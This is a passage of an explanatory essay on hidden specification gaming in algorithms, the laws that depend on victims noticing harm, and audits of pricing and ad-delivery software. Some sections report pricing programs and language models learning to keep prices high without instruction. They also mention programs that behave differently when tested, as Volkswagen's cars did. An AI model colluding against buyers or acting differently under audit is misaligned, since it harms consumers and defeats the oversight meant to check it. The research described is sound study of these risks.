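This is a good reason not to ban every imperfect proxy, but it does not make hidden gaming harmless. Suppose human decisions prevent 50 units of harm, a flawed system prevents 70, and the same system with a better target would prevent 90. The flawed system does better than people, but as long as its flaw goes undiscovered, 20 units of preventable harm still occur. The hospital could have kept its algorithm and changed what it predicted.

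The flawed system also may not be better. Research suggests the 42 percent is possible, but a city would have to check whether its own system achieved it. Even an average improvement can hide harm to some people, since those who lose from a bad proxy may not be the ones who gain from faster or cheaper decisions.

### Whether narrow systems do limited damage

In 2021, Rudner and Toner expected specification problems to do little harm as long as people used machine learning for simple, narrow tasks, such as recommending products or detecting credit card fraud. They thought engineers would often notice problems quickly, and that where they did not, "the damage is likely to be limited". They also expected the fixed rules that many companies use alongside their models to prevent some unwanted behaviour.

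For card fraud, this is reasonable. If the system lets a fraudulent payment through, the cardholder is likely to complain and the bank may have to cover the loss. If it blocks an honest payment, the customer finds out at the till. The bank and its customers learn of many mistakes, and the bank has a reason to correct them.

But a narrow task can affect many people. The hospital algorithm only predicted costs, and researchers had exposed its fault two years before Rudner and Toner wrote. Their examples of misspecification, Amazon's résumé ratings and the recommendation of posts and videos, were also fairly narrow tasks. The total damage depends on the loss to each person, how many people the system affects, and how long the fault lasts. A pricing fault that costs 50 million customers $2 each a year would cost them $500 million over five years, and hardly any of them would notice.

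Rudner and Toner were stating what was likely, so a few serious cases do not prove them wrong. Nor can we tell from known cases how much damage the undiscovered ones do on average. But the known cases show that a system's narrowness is a poor guide to whether it is safe to leave unchecked. A better test is whether the people who bear the losses can recognise them and whether anyone who can change the system will hear about them.

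Their expectation applied only while machine learning had narrow uses. They thought specification problems might begin to "bite" as systems took on more complex tasks. Until researchers had better ways to convey what people want, they considered machine learning suited only to tightly prescribed settings. Companies have since released general-purpose chatbots and coding agents to the public, although developers still cannot guarantee that they will do what people intend.

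## Laws that depend on a complaint

Many of the laws that could stop hidden gaming apply only after someone notices something wrong. Others require the company to disclose information first, so they can help people who suspect nothing. The table shows who must act first under the main American and European rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's data protection law.

| Rule | Who acts first | What the person receives |
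|---|---|---|
| US credit law | The lender, after a refusal | The main reasons, or an offer to supply them |
| GDPR duty to inform | The organisation, when it obtains her data | General information about automated decisions |
| GDPR right of access | The person, by asking | An explanation of how the system reached her result |
| AI Act duty to inform | The deployer | Notice that a high-risk AI system is in use |
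| AI Act right to an explanation | The person, after a decision that harms her | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | The person, by suing | Evidence, and compensation for some kinds of loss |

### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an American lender that refuses a completed application must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days. It must give her specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot just reply that her score was too low or that she failed to meet its internal standards. If it used a scoring model, the reasons must be factors that the model scored, and it cannot leave out a main reason, even if it looks odd. The official commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

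A notice that gives the reason for a denial can make an applicant suspicious for the first time. An applicant who learns that she was denied a loan because of her car's age may well ask what that has to do with repaying it.

But the commentary also allows the lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. It advises against more than four reasons and accepts different ways of choosing them. A lender may pick the factors on which she scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or for all applicants. Suppose she scores 10 points for income and 12 for credit history. Applicants who only just passed average 20 and 15, while all applicants average 22 and 30. The first method makes income the main reason, because she is 10 points behind on income and 3 on credit history. The second makes credit history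 the main reason, because she is 18 points behind on that and 12 on income. Both notices would be honest, but she couldn't tell from either whether the model's objective was sensible.

If a borrower asks for a loan at 7 percent and accepts one at 9 percent, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not treat this as a refusal, so the lender does not have to give her reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to notify a borrower when her credit report leads them to offer materially worse terms than many other customers receive, but they can instead give every applicant her credit score. Federal law does not generally require employers to explain why they rejected an applicant, but they must notify her if they did so because of an outside agency's report, such as a background check.

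The duty to give reasons remained in force in 2026, and because it is in the statute, only Congress can repeal it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, told lenders in 2022 that using a complicated model did not excuse vague reasons. In November 2025, under new leadership, it proposed to end liability under the act for disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The proposal did not change the notices, but it would make them less useful. An applicant who discovered that a lender had rejected her because of a bad proxy would have a much weaker federal discrimination claim unless she could show that the lender meant to discriminate.

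### What a European can ask

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. National Law Review gives lost income, refused credit and a rejected job application as examples. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

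The organisation must also tell people in advance that it makes such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. It usually does this in a privacy notice, which describes the system only in general terms. An applicant has to use her right of access to find out whether the system treated her badly.

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what people can demand to know about an automated decision made about them. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. The court held that the credit-rating company must explain, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that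 the company might say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

An explanation of this kind could expose a poor proxy. If a hospital told a patient that she would have got a place in a care programme had her medical bills been $2,000 higher last year, she would see at once that something was wrong. An explanation of a hiring tool's score would often reveal less. An applicant might learn that her score would have been higher without a two-year gap in her employment, and conclude that employers dislike gaps. The explanation shows only how the same system would score a slightly different applicant, so she would not learn how a better system would have treated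 her.

The patient would also have to ask about a score she had probably never heard of. If a doctor made the final choice, the hospital could argue that the decision was not made by software alone. The Court of Justice narrowed this defence in 2023 by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. To use that ruling, though, the patient would have to show how much the doctors relied on the score, which researchers needed access to the enrolment records to establish.

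PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know of their right to human intervention. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn Article 22, which grants this right, from an individual right into a set of conditions for automated decisions. Companies could then let software alone make a decision even where a person could have made it.

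### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR misses, because its right to an explanation applies even when a person makes the final decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the act's Annex III, such as one used for hiring, credit scoring or access to public benefits, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision only if she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

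An employer could meet this duty by explaining that software ranked the applicants, that a recruiter interviewed the top 20 and that experience counted most. The act does not expressly require the employer to explain why the model ranked one applicant 21st, and the employer may not know. Video feeds and ordinary chatbots are not in Annex III, so the right does not cover the people they mislead or flatter.

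The act separately requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people, including those who suspect nothing, when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. A job applicant would at least learn that software had a part in her rejection. But if most large employers use such tools, she will receive the same notice from nearly all of them, whether their tools are good or bad.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, a date National Law Review also gives. The right to an explanation probably applies from December 2027 too, because it covers only high-risk systems and the Commission's proposal for the amendments also postponed the rules that define them. A lawyer could argue that the right has applied since August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from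 most of the postponed requirements.

### The drivers whom Uber's software blocked

In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros under the GDPR's ban on automated decisions. It handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had monitored drivers' behaviour and customers' ratings, and blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings. The authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

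*Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL, describes a single collective complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, submitted it in 2020 and added to it in 2021. Some accounts instead mention complaints from 171 drivers.

Uber disputes the findings and has appealed. CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, includes the company's claims that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent ones. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions and other years, and the authority has not published a total.

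The drivers were in a good position to complain. Their income stopped suddenly, they knew which company had stopped it, and they could find others in the same situation. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, helped them request data about the decisions. If the software had sent low-rated drivers slightly fewer trips, each might have blamed a quiet week. Even with the drivers' advantages, the fine came six years after the complaint and four years after the end of the period the fine covers.

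The case also did not depend on how well Uber's proxies measured good service. A customer's rating, for example, can also reflect heavy traffic or the customer's prejudices. PPC Land points out that the GDPR allows companies to score and block drivers, but not by software alone unless an exemption applies and safeguards are in place. Uber could comply by having an employee review each case. National Law Review expects that a nominal review would not be enough, but even a careful reviewer looks at one driver at a time. If customers rated drivers with foreign accents half a star lower, the reviewer would see only an ordinary low rating in each driver's file.

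### The Australian aged-care tool

Since November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much help older Australians receive at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the level of funding, and another sets the person's place in the queue. The assessor cannot change either result, even if it is clinically inappropriate.

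The tool uses a rules-based algorithm to set funding levels, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. So, like Volkswagen's software, it was opaque mainly because it was kept secret.

Families, assessors and advocacy groups made hundreds of complaints. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that he at first examined the complaints but not the tool.

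His report of 26 October went further. It found that the health department's administration of the system was unreasonable and that the public could not tell how answers became results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had cited 22,000 trials of the tool's questions and more than 200,000 assessments, but Anderson said the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he could not yet say whether outside experts could reproduce its results.

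He did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so the report does not prove specification gaming. It does show that complaints can force an inquiry into an opaque system, in this case partly because assessors complained too. An assessor has met the person, sees the result straight away and can compare it with other cases. Patients whom the American hospital algorithm passed over had no one in that position.

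Complaints were still a poor measure of the problem. Aged Care Guide lists the outcomes of 541 requests for review:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59 percent of the decisions they ruled on. People with doubtful results are more likely to ask for a review, so this figure is not the error rate for all decisions. People who never asked may also have received wrong results. If the tool handles about 200,000 assessments a year, these requests concern well under 1 percent of them. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) adds that the ombudsman criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to find faults.

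Anderson recommended changing the law so that assessors could replace an inappropriate result. Their overrides would also provide evidence of problems with the tool, even if no family had complained. If assessors overrode 2 percent of results overall but 20 percent for people with dementia, the department would know to examine how the tool assesses people with dementia. The government plans a narrower change, which would allow a review in exceptional circumstances from January 2027, and has announced an independent review of the tool. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November a Senate committee also called for an override.

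An override works best when a result is obviously wrong. If the tool placed everyone with early dementia one level too low, each result might look reasonable to the assessor, who would soon start to see that level as normal.

### Suing the manufacturer

A person who sues over an opaque system usually has to prove how it failed. O'Sullivan (2026) objects in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that this puts the burden of proof on the party with the least information. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive reduces this burden for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI, as a product.

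The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume some of these points in certain circumstances:

- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
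- It presumes that the defect caused the damage if she has proved the defect and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it.
- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove despite the disclosure, and she shows that what she cannot fully prove is at least likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Even so, the last one directly addresses opacity, because a claimant no longer has to explain what happened inside a neural network.

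The presumptions help less when the harm is hidden. Suppose a European patient sued over an algorithm like the American hospital's, claiming that her diabetes had worsened because she did not get a place in the care programme. The published study would help her show a defect, if a court accepted that a poor choice of target made the software unsafe. But most Black patients who missed automatic selection would have missed it under the fairer rule too, so the fact that she was not selected would not by itself show that the defect had probably kept her out.

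The directive also compensates individuals only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. Under its recitals, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability. This rules out the rejected job applicant, the borrower who paid too much interest, and someone who lost a friend after a chatbot took his side in a quarrel. A person who fell ill after she stopped taking her medication on a chatbot's advice might have a claim, but she would probably already know whom to blame.

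The time limits partly allow for late discovery. A claimant has three years to sue from the day she knew, or reasonably should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. But the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. An applicant who learned after 12 years that a tool had marked her down would be too late even if the directive covered her loss.

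A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have covered more kinds of loss. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, which in some countries include claims for financial loss or discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems, but only if the claim was plausible. In some cases, they could also have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year.

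### Claiming together

A collective claim makes small losses worth pursuing. If a pricing fault costs 50,000 people 40 euros each and a lawsuit costs 500,000 euros, nobody will sue alone, but together they have lost 2 million euros. A group also needs only one member to notice the problem. If each of the 50,000 has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is

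1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 99 percent.

Hakkarainen (2021), in *Naming something collective does not make it so*, argues for collective protection. Algorithms sort people into groups and treat them accordingly, so she considers algorithmic discrimination a collective harm, which a procedure built around one person's dispute does not fit. She cites a ranking that the food delivery company Deliveroo used to give its highest-ranked riders the best shifts. A court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that the ranking discriminated because it ignored riders' reasons for not working. Deliveroo had used attendance as a proxy for reliability, so illness counted the same as carelessness. A single rider could explain a missed shift, but the rule disadvantaged everyone with a good reason to be absent.

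However, somebody still has to notice the fault. The 99 percent figure holds only if each person has some chance of discovering it from their own experience. If only a comparison of thousands of records would reveal the fault, each person's chance is close to zero, and adding more people barely raises the chance that anyone notices. Uber's drivers could join a collective complaint because each driver already knew that the company had blocked their account.

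Organisations can bring some cases even when no victim complains. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, approved bodies can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without proving that any individual consumer lost money. But they still need to know which practice to challenge, and the directive protects consumers, so it doesn't cover most job applicants.

Hakkarainen largely accepts the objection. She considers existing class actions inadequate, partly because algorithms create groups that the law does not recognise. In one of her examples, a Finnish tribunal found unlawful discrimination after a credit-scoring system refused a man credit based on a combination of features that included his gender, age and place of residence. Few people with the same combination would know they belonged to a group. She would therefore make public authorities responsible for detecting biased algorithms,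 since the people harmed have few ways to get the information. She only sketches how this would work, and she notes that under many existing data protection and equality laws, the authorities usually wait for an individual to complain.

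## Laws that ask for intent or agreement: learned pricing

An authority that investigates without waiting for a complaint may still be unable to act, because some laws require proof of what people intended or agreed. Laws against price-fixing, for example, developed to deal with competitors who agree on a price, but many sellers now leave pricing to software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015.

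### Profit as a proxy

A company that trains pricing software usually rewards it for profit. A seller can earn more by following demand closely, by winning customers from a rival, or by keeping its prices high while its rivals do the same. The profit figure does not show which of these happened.

Buyers pay more whatever the seller intended, but whether high prices count as specification gaming depends on what the seller wanted. If it wanted to make money by competing, software that learns not to compete defeats that purpose. If it wanted as much profit as the law allows, the software may have done what it was meant to do, because competitors can often keep prices high without breaking the law.

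Buyers are unlikely to notice, because they never see the price that competition would have produced. A customer who pays $60 when the shop next door charges $66 may think she has found a bargain, even if competition would have brought both prices down to about $50.

### How two programs learned not to compete

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could arrive at high prices by themselves. They simulated a market with two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. If each seller set its best price without considering the future, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92. The programs could choose from 15 prices covering slightly more than this range.

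Each program used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from charging each price *a* in each situation *s*, where the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. After every period, it updated one entry:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *π* is the profit the program has just earned, and the last term is its estimate of the most it can earn from the new situation *s*′. The number *α* sets how much a new result counts, and *δ*, which was 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly often chose the price with the highest estimate. The formula doesn't include the rival's profit, and the programs could communicate only through their prices.

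The researchers measured the outcome by

Δ = (*π* − *π*_competitive) / (*π*_monopoly − *π*_competitive),

which is 0 if the sellers earn only the competitive profit and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. Across the learning settings they tried, the average was between 0.70 and 0.90. With three sellers it was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have learned badly. The researchers therefore waited until the programs had settled and forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. The two then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 percent on average.

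The researchers also tested programs that had no memory of past prices and so could not punish a rival. In another test, the programs gave little weight to the future, so the threat of punishment would not deter them. Prices came close to the competitive level in both cases, which is good evidence that the threat of a price war was keeping prices high.

### Whether it happens in real markets

The programs learned very slowly, taking an average of 850,000 periods to settle at the midpoint of the settings. That is about 97 years if sellers change prices every hour, or eight years if they change them every five minutes. Prices began to rise well before the programs settled, and a company could train its software in a simulation first. But when the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time,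 though not quite to its old level.

Other researchers doubt that the programs had learned to collude at all. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) cite a 2022 study by den Boer and colleagues that found too little evidence that the same kind of program systematically learns collusive strategies. They also cite Abada and Lambin (2023), who showed that prices can look collusive because programs have explored too little. But they also cite Klein (2021), who found a similar pattern of reward and punishment. Buyers pay too much whether programs collude or explore too little, but a seller can correct poor exploration more easily, because it can earn more by trying lower prices.

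The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in pricing typical of such software. A station might adopt the software because its market was already changing, which would distort a simple comparison, so they used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict adoption at each station.

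In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adopting the pricing software raised profit margins by 9 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had just been better at judging demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software but rose by 28 percent when both did, as would be expected if competition had weakened. But the researchers inferred adoption from prices, so the study cannot show how the software set them.

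Language models may not need as long to learn. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in simulated markets. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless changes to their instructions substantially affected how high prices went. A seller could therefore raise prices by rewording a prompt, without realising that the new wording had weakened competition.

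More recent work extends these results to other kinds of market. *Institutional AI* (2026) sets out to replicate an experiment in which language models with lasting memory divided up several products instead of competing for all of them, though they could not communicate directly. It also cites research by Affonso (2026) in which a platform and its sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. These are simulations, and real markets have changing costs, new competitors and many different pricing programs. In an article on competition policy, Calvano and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is hard to assess, which still seems fair.

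### What competition law requires

The Sherman Act of 1890 makes price-fixing agreements illegal in the United States. Tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high by anticipating each other's reactions, does not by itself break that law. Hartline and colleagues note that courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but look for more than parallel prices, such as signs that the sellers did not act independently.

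Courts have a practical reason for this rule. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 1988 that high parallel prices were undesirable but that a workable remedy was almost impossible to devise. Although a court can order competitors to stop meeting, it can hardly order a shop to set its prices without considering that its neighbour will match a price cut.

EU law is somewhat broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), travel agencies used a booking system whose administrator sent them a message about a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they had objected publicly or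 had other evidence to the contrary.

EU law lets a company adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. In the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Article 102 can apply to unfairly high prices even without an agreement, but only if one company dominates the market or several dominate it together.

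If two sellers' pricing programs learned as those in Calvano and colleagues' simulation did, the sellers would therefore probably not violate the Sherman Act or Article 101. Nobody would have intended the result, as with Schneier's engine controller. Even a seller that discovered why its prices were high and left the software running would not have made an agreement with its rival.

### RealPage and the shared vendor

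The largest American case about pricing software concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Tenants began suing the company and about 50 large apartment owners and managers in late 2022. They allege that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about rents and occupancy, and that the software used it to recommend higher rents to all of them.

If the allegations are true, the RealPage case differs from independent learning because a court could examine how the landlords were connected through their shared vendor. Each landlord had a contract with RealPage, supplied data to it and received its recommendations. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. RealPage's software also probably did not game its specification, since landlords bought it to increase their revenue.

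On 15 October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements under which 41 landlords and property managers will pay about $360 million. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that the settlements do not cover RealPage and that the case continues against it and the remaining defendants, although Strupp (2026) treats the case as settled in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The landlords deny wrongdoing. The settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court has not decided who is right.

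RealPage has separately settled with the Justice Department without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to stop using competing landlords' confidential data to help set rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* summarises a law firm's point that such settlements can treat training a model on competitors' data differently from using the data to recommend a price. Banning the use of competitors' data in recommendations would not necessarily remove what a model had already learned from it.

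Several states are still suing. In May 2026 a federal judge let New Jersey's claims proceed against RealPage and most of the landlords, because the state alleged that all but one of the landlords had largely handed their pricing decisions to RealPage (Koenig, 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*). In July a court ruled that five attorneys general may seek fines and court orders, but not money for residents whose claims the private settlements cover (Koenig, 2026, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). A judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's case (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

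### What the new state laws reach

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits anyone from using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or from coercing others to adopt its recommendations. It also makes lawsuits easier to begin, because a complaint need only make a conspiracy plausible, without ruling out independent action. But the claimant must still prove conspiracy or coercion to win.

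New York went further for rented homes with a law that took effect in December 2025. The law bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents using recommendations from software with a "coordinating function". It treats following such recommendations as an unlawful agreement, so the state would not have to prove that landlords agreed with one another.

On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the state from enforcing that provision. She held that price recommendations are commercial speech protected by the First Amendment and that the provision probably restricted more speech than necessary. Her main concern was that the provision treated public and confidential data alike, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test*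 (2026) reports that she called the decision a "close call".

The order leaves in place a separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete, including by supplying software. In October, New York asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request, as Monterose (2026) reports in *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

New Jersey's law, which takes effect in July 2027, is tied more closely than New York's to competitors' non-public information, which may make it easier to defend in court. But the programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulation needed only each other's prices, which any shopper can see, so a law limited to confidential data would not cover them. New York's broader wording came closer to covering them, and it faced First Amendment objections partly for that reason.

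### Judging prices instead of agreements

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose to judge pricing software by its results. Their test asks whether a seller could have earned more by consistently replacing some of its prices with others, given what its rivals charged. If *p*_t is the price in period *t*, *x*_t(*p*) is the quantity the seller would have sold at price *p*, and *c* is its cost, its profit at that price is

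*u*_t(*p*) = (*p* − *c*) *x*_t(*p*).

The seller's calibrated regret over *T* periods is then

max_σ (1/*T*) Σ_t [*u*_t(σ(*p*_t)) − *u*_t(*p*_t)],

where σ is a rule such as "whenever you charged $60, charge $52 instead". A seller that competes well should have almost no regret after enough periods, because no such rule would have improved its profit by much. A seller that keeps its price high to avoid a price war has regret, because the formula takes its rivals' actual prices as given and ignores how they would have retaliated.

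In one of the paper's examples, converted to dollars, two sellers have costs of $10 and $20 per unit. Each customer values each product at a random amount between $0 and $100 and buys at most one. Competing sellers would charge about $50 and $55, while colluding sellers would charge about $60 and $66. At the higher prices, the first seller earns about $17.11 per potential customer. If it charged $52 while its rival stayed at $66, it would earn about $17.73. This 62-cent difference is its regret per potential customer, and a regulator that knew its costs could see that it was not competing.

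A regulator usually does not know the seller's costs. If the first seller's cost were about $26 instead of $10, its best price against a rival charging $66 would be $60. Hartline and colleagues therefore fail a seller only if its prices make no sense at any plausible cost. In this example, a seller that always charged $60 would pass.

Price wars are easier to detect. If both sellers sometimes dropped to $40, that would be the first seller's best price only if its cost were slightly below zero. No single cost could explain both $60 and $40, so a seller that often moved between them would fail the test. But successful collusion involves few price wars, so the test may miss the most stable cases. As a partial solution, Hartline and colleagues suggest that when a platform asks sellers to enter their costs, the regulator could require prices to be competitive at those costs.

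The regulator also needs to know how much the seller would have sold at other prices. In the 2024 version, the software has to try every price occasionally and record how likely it was to choose each one. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes this requirement by calculating the highest regret consistent with the data. The paper also shows that checking only whether one fixed price would have been better throughout is not enough, because a rival could manipulate software that passed this test into charging too much.

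Calvano and colleagues suggest another approach, in which authorities obtain suspected programs and test them in a simulated market. An investigator could then force a price cut and watch the response. But their results show that a program tested against an unfamiliar rival may lose most of its collusive profit, so the authority would need to test the actual competitors' programs together. Hartline and colleagues add that simulated conditions may differ from real ones and that a program could behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Their audit avoids this problem by using records of real sales.

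### The risk of punishing lawful prices

An outcome test could also penalise innocent sellers. Hartline and colleagues allow prices to rise together when sellers respond to the same information. Hotels in a business district, for example, can all charge more during the week because they know demand is higher. But their 2024 model assumes each seller's cost stays fixed. A petrol station's wholesale costs change constantly, so a test that ignored those changes could mistake an ordinary price change for the end of a price war.

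False alarms are a problem here too if collusion is rare. If 200 of 10,000 sellers collude, and a test catches 80 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the others, about three quarters of the sellers it flags will be innocent. More data would reduce errors due to chance, but not errors due to a wrong assumption about costs.

The test also answers Breyer's objection in a way some sellers would consider unfair. It requires software to set prices as if its rivals' prices were fixed, while a human manager may lawfully decide against a price cut because they expect a rival to match it. Hartline and colleagues reply that software that competes well can pass without losing much profit. They present the audit as a possible per se rule, under which failing would be illegal whatever the seller's reasons. Legislators would have to create such a rule and decide whether a shop that replaced its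 software with a manager could keep charging the same high price.

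## Laws that make someone else look

Some rules require someone to examine a system before anyone has complained about it. What examiners find depends on who they are, what they are allowed to see, who pays for the work, and whether they examine the proxy or only the outputs. Facebook's delivery of job and housing adverts is an unusually full example because outsiders first tested it on their own initiative, and a court settlement then required the company to measure and correct it.

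### Buying adverts to test the platform

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget, and the platform's software decides which members of that audience see the advert. Whenever the software has room to show someone an advert, it runs an auction among the adverts aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

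total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will click on an advert, or do whatever else the advertiser wants. It is a proxy for whether the advert is worth showing to that person. If women have clicked less often than men on adverts for forestry jobs, accurate predictions will keep those adverts from many women who would have applied, and those women won't know that they missed them.

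Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019) how an outsider could detect this. They bought adverts for different jobs and gave them all the same target audience and budget, so the advertiser's choices could not explain a difference in who saw them. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male, and adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female. Adverts for taxi company jobs reached an audience that was about 75 percent Black.

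Facebook told advertisers the sex and region of the people they reached, but not their race. The researchers took names from North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, and uploaded lists of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, so that a viewer's region indicated their probable race. They also ran adverts with pictures so close to transparent that people saw a blank space, though software could still read the image. Delivery was still skewed, which meant that Facebook had classified the pictures automatically and was not just responding to what viewers did.

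The researchers paid for their own ads and had no more access than any other customer. They could show that ad delivery was skewed, but they couldn't see the predictions behind it or make Facebook change them.

### What the settlement made Meta measure

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over its housing adverts and announced a settlement the same day. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. More importantly, the settlement required Meta to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

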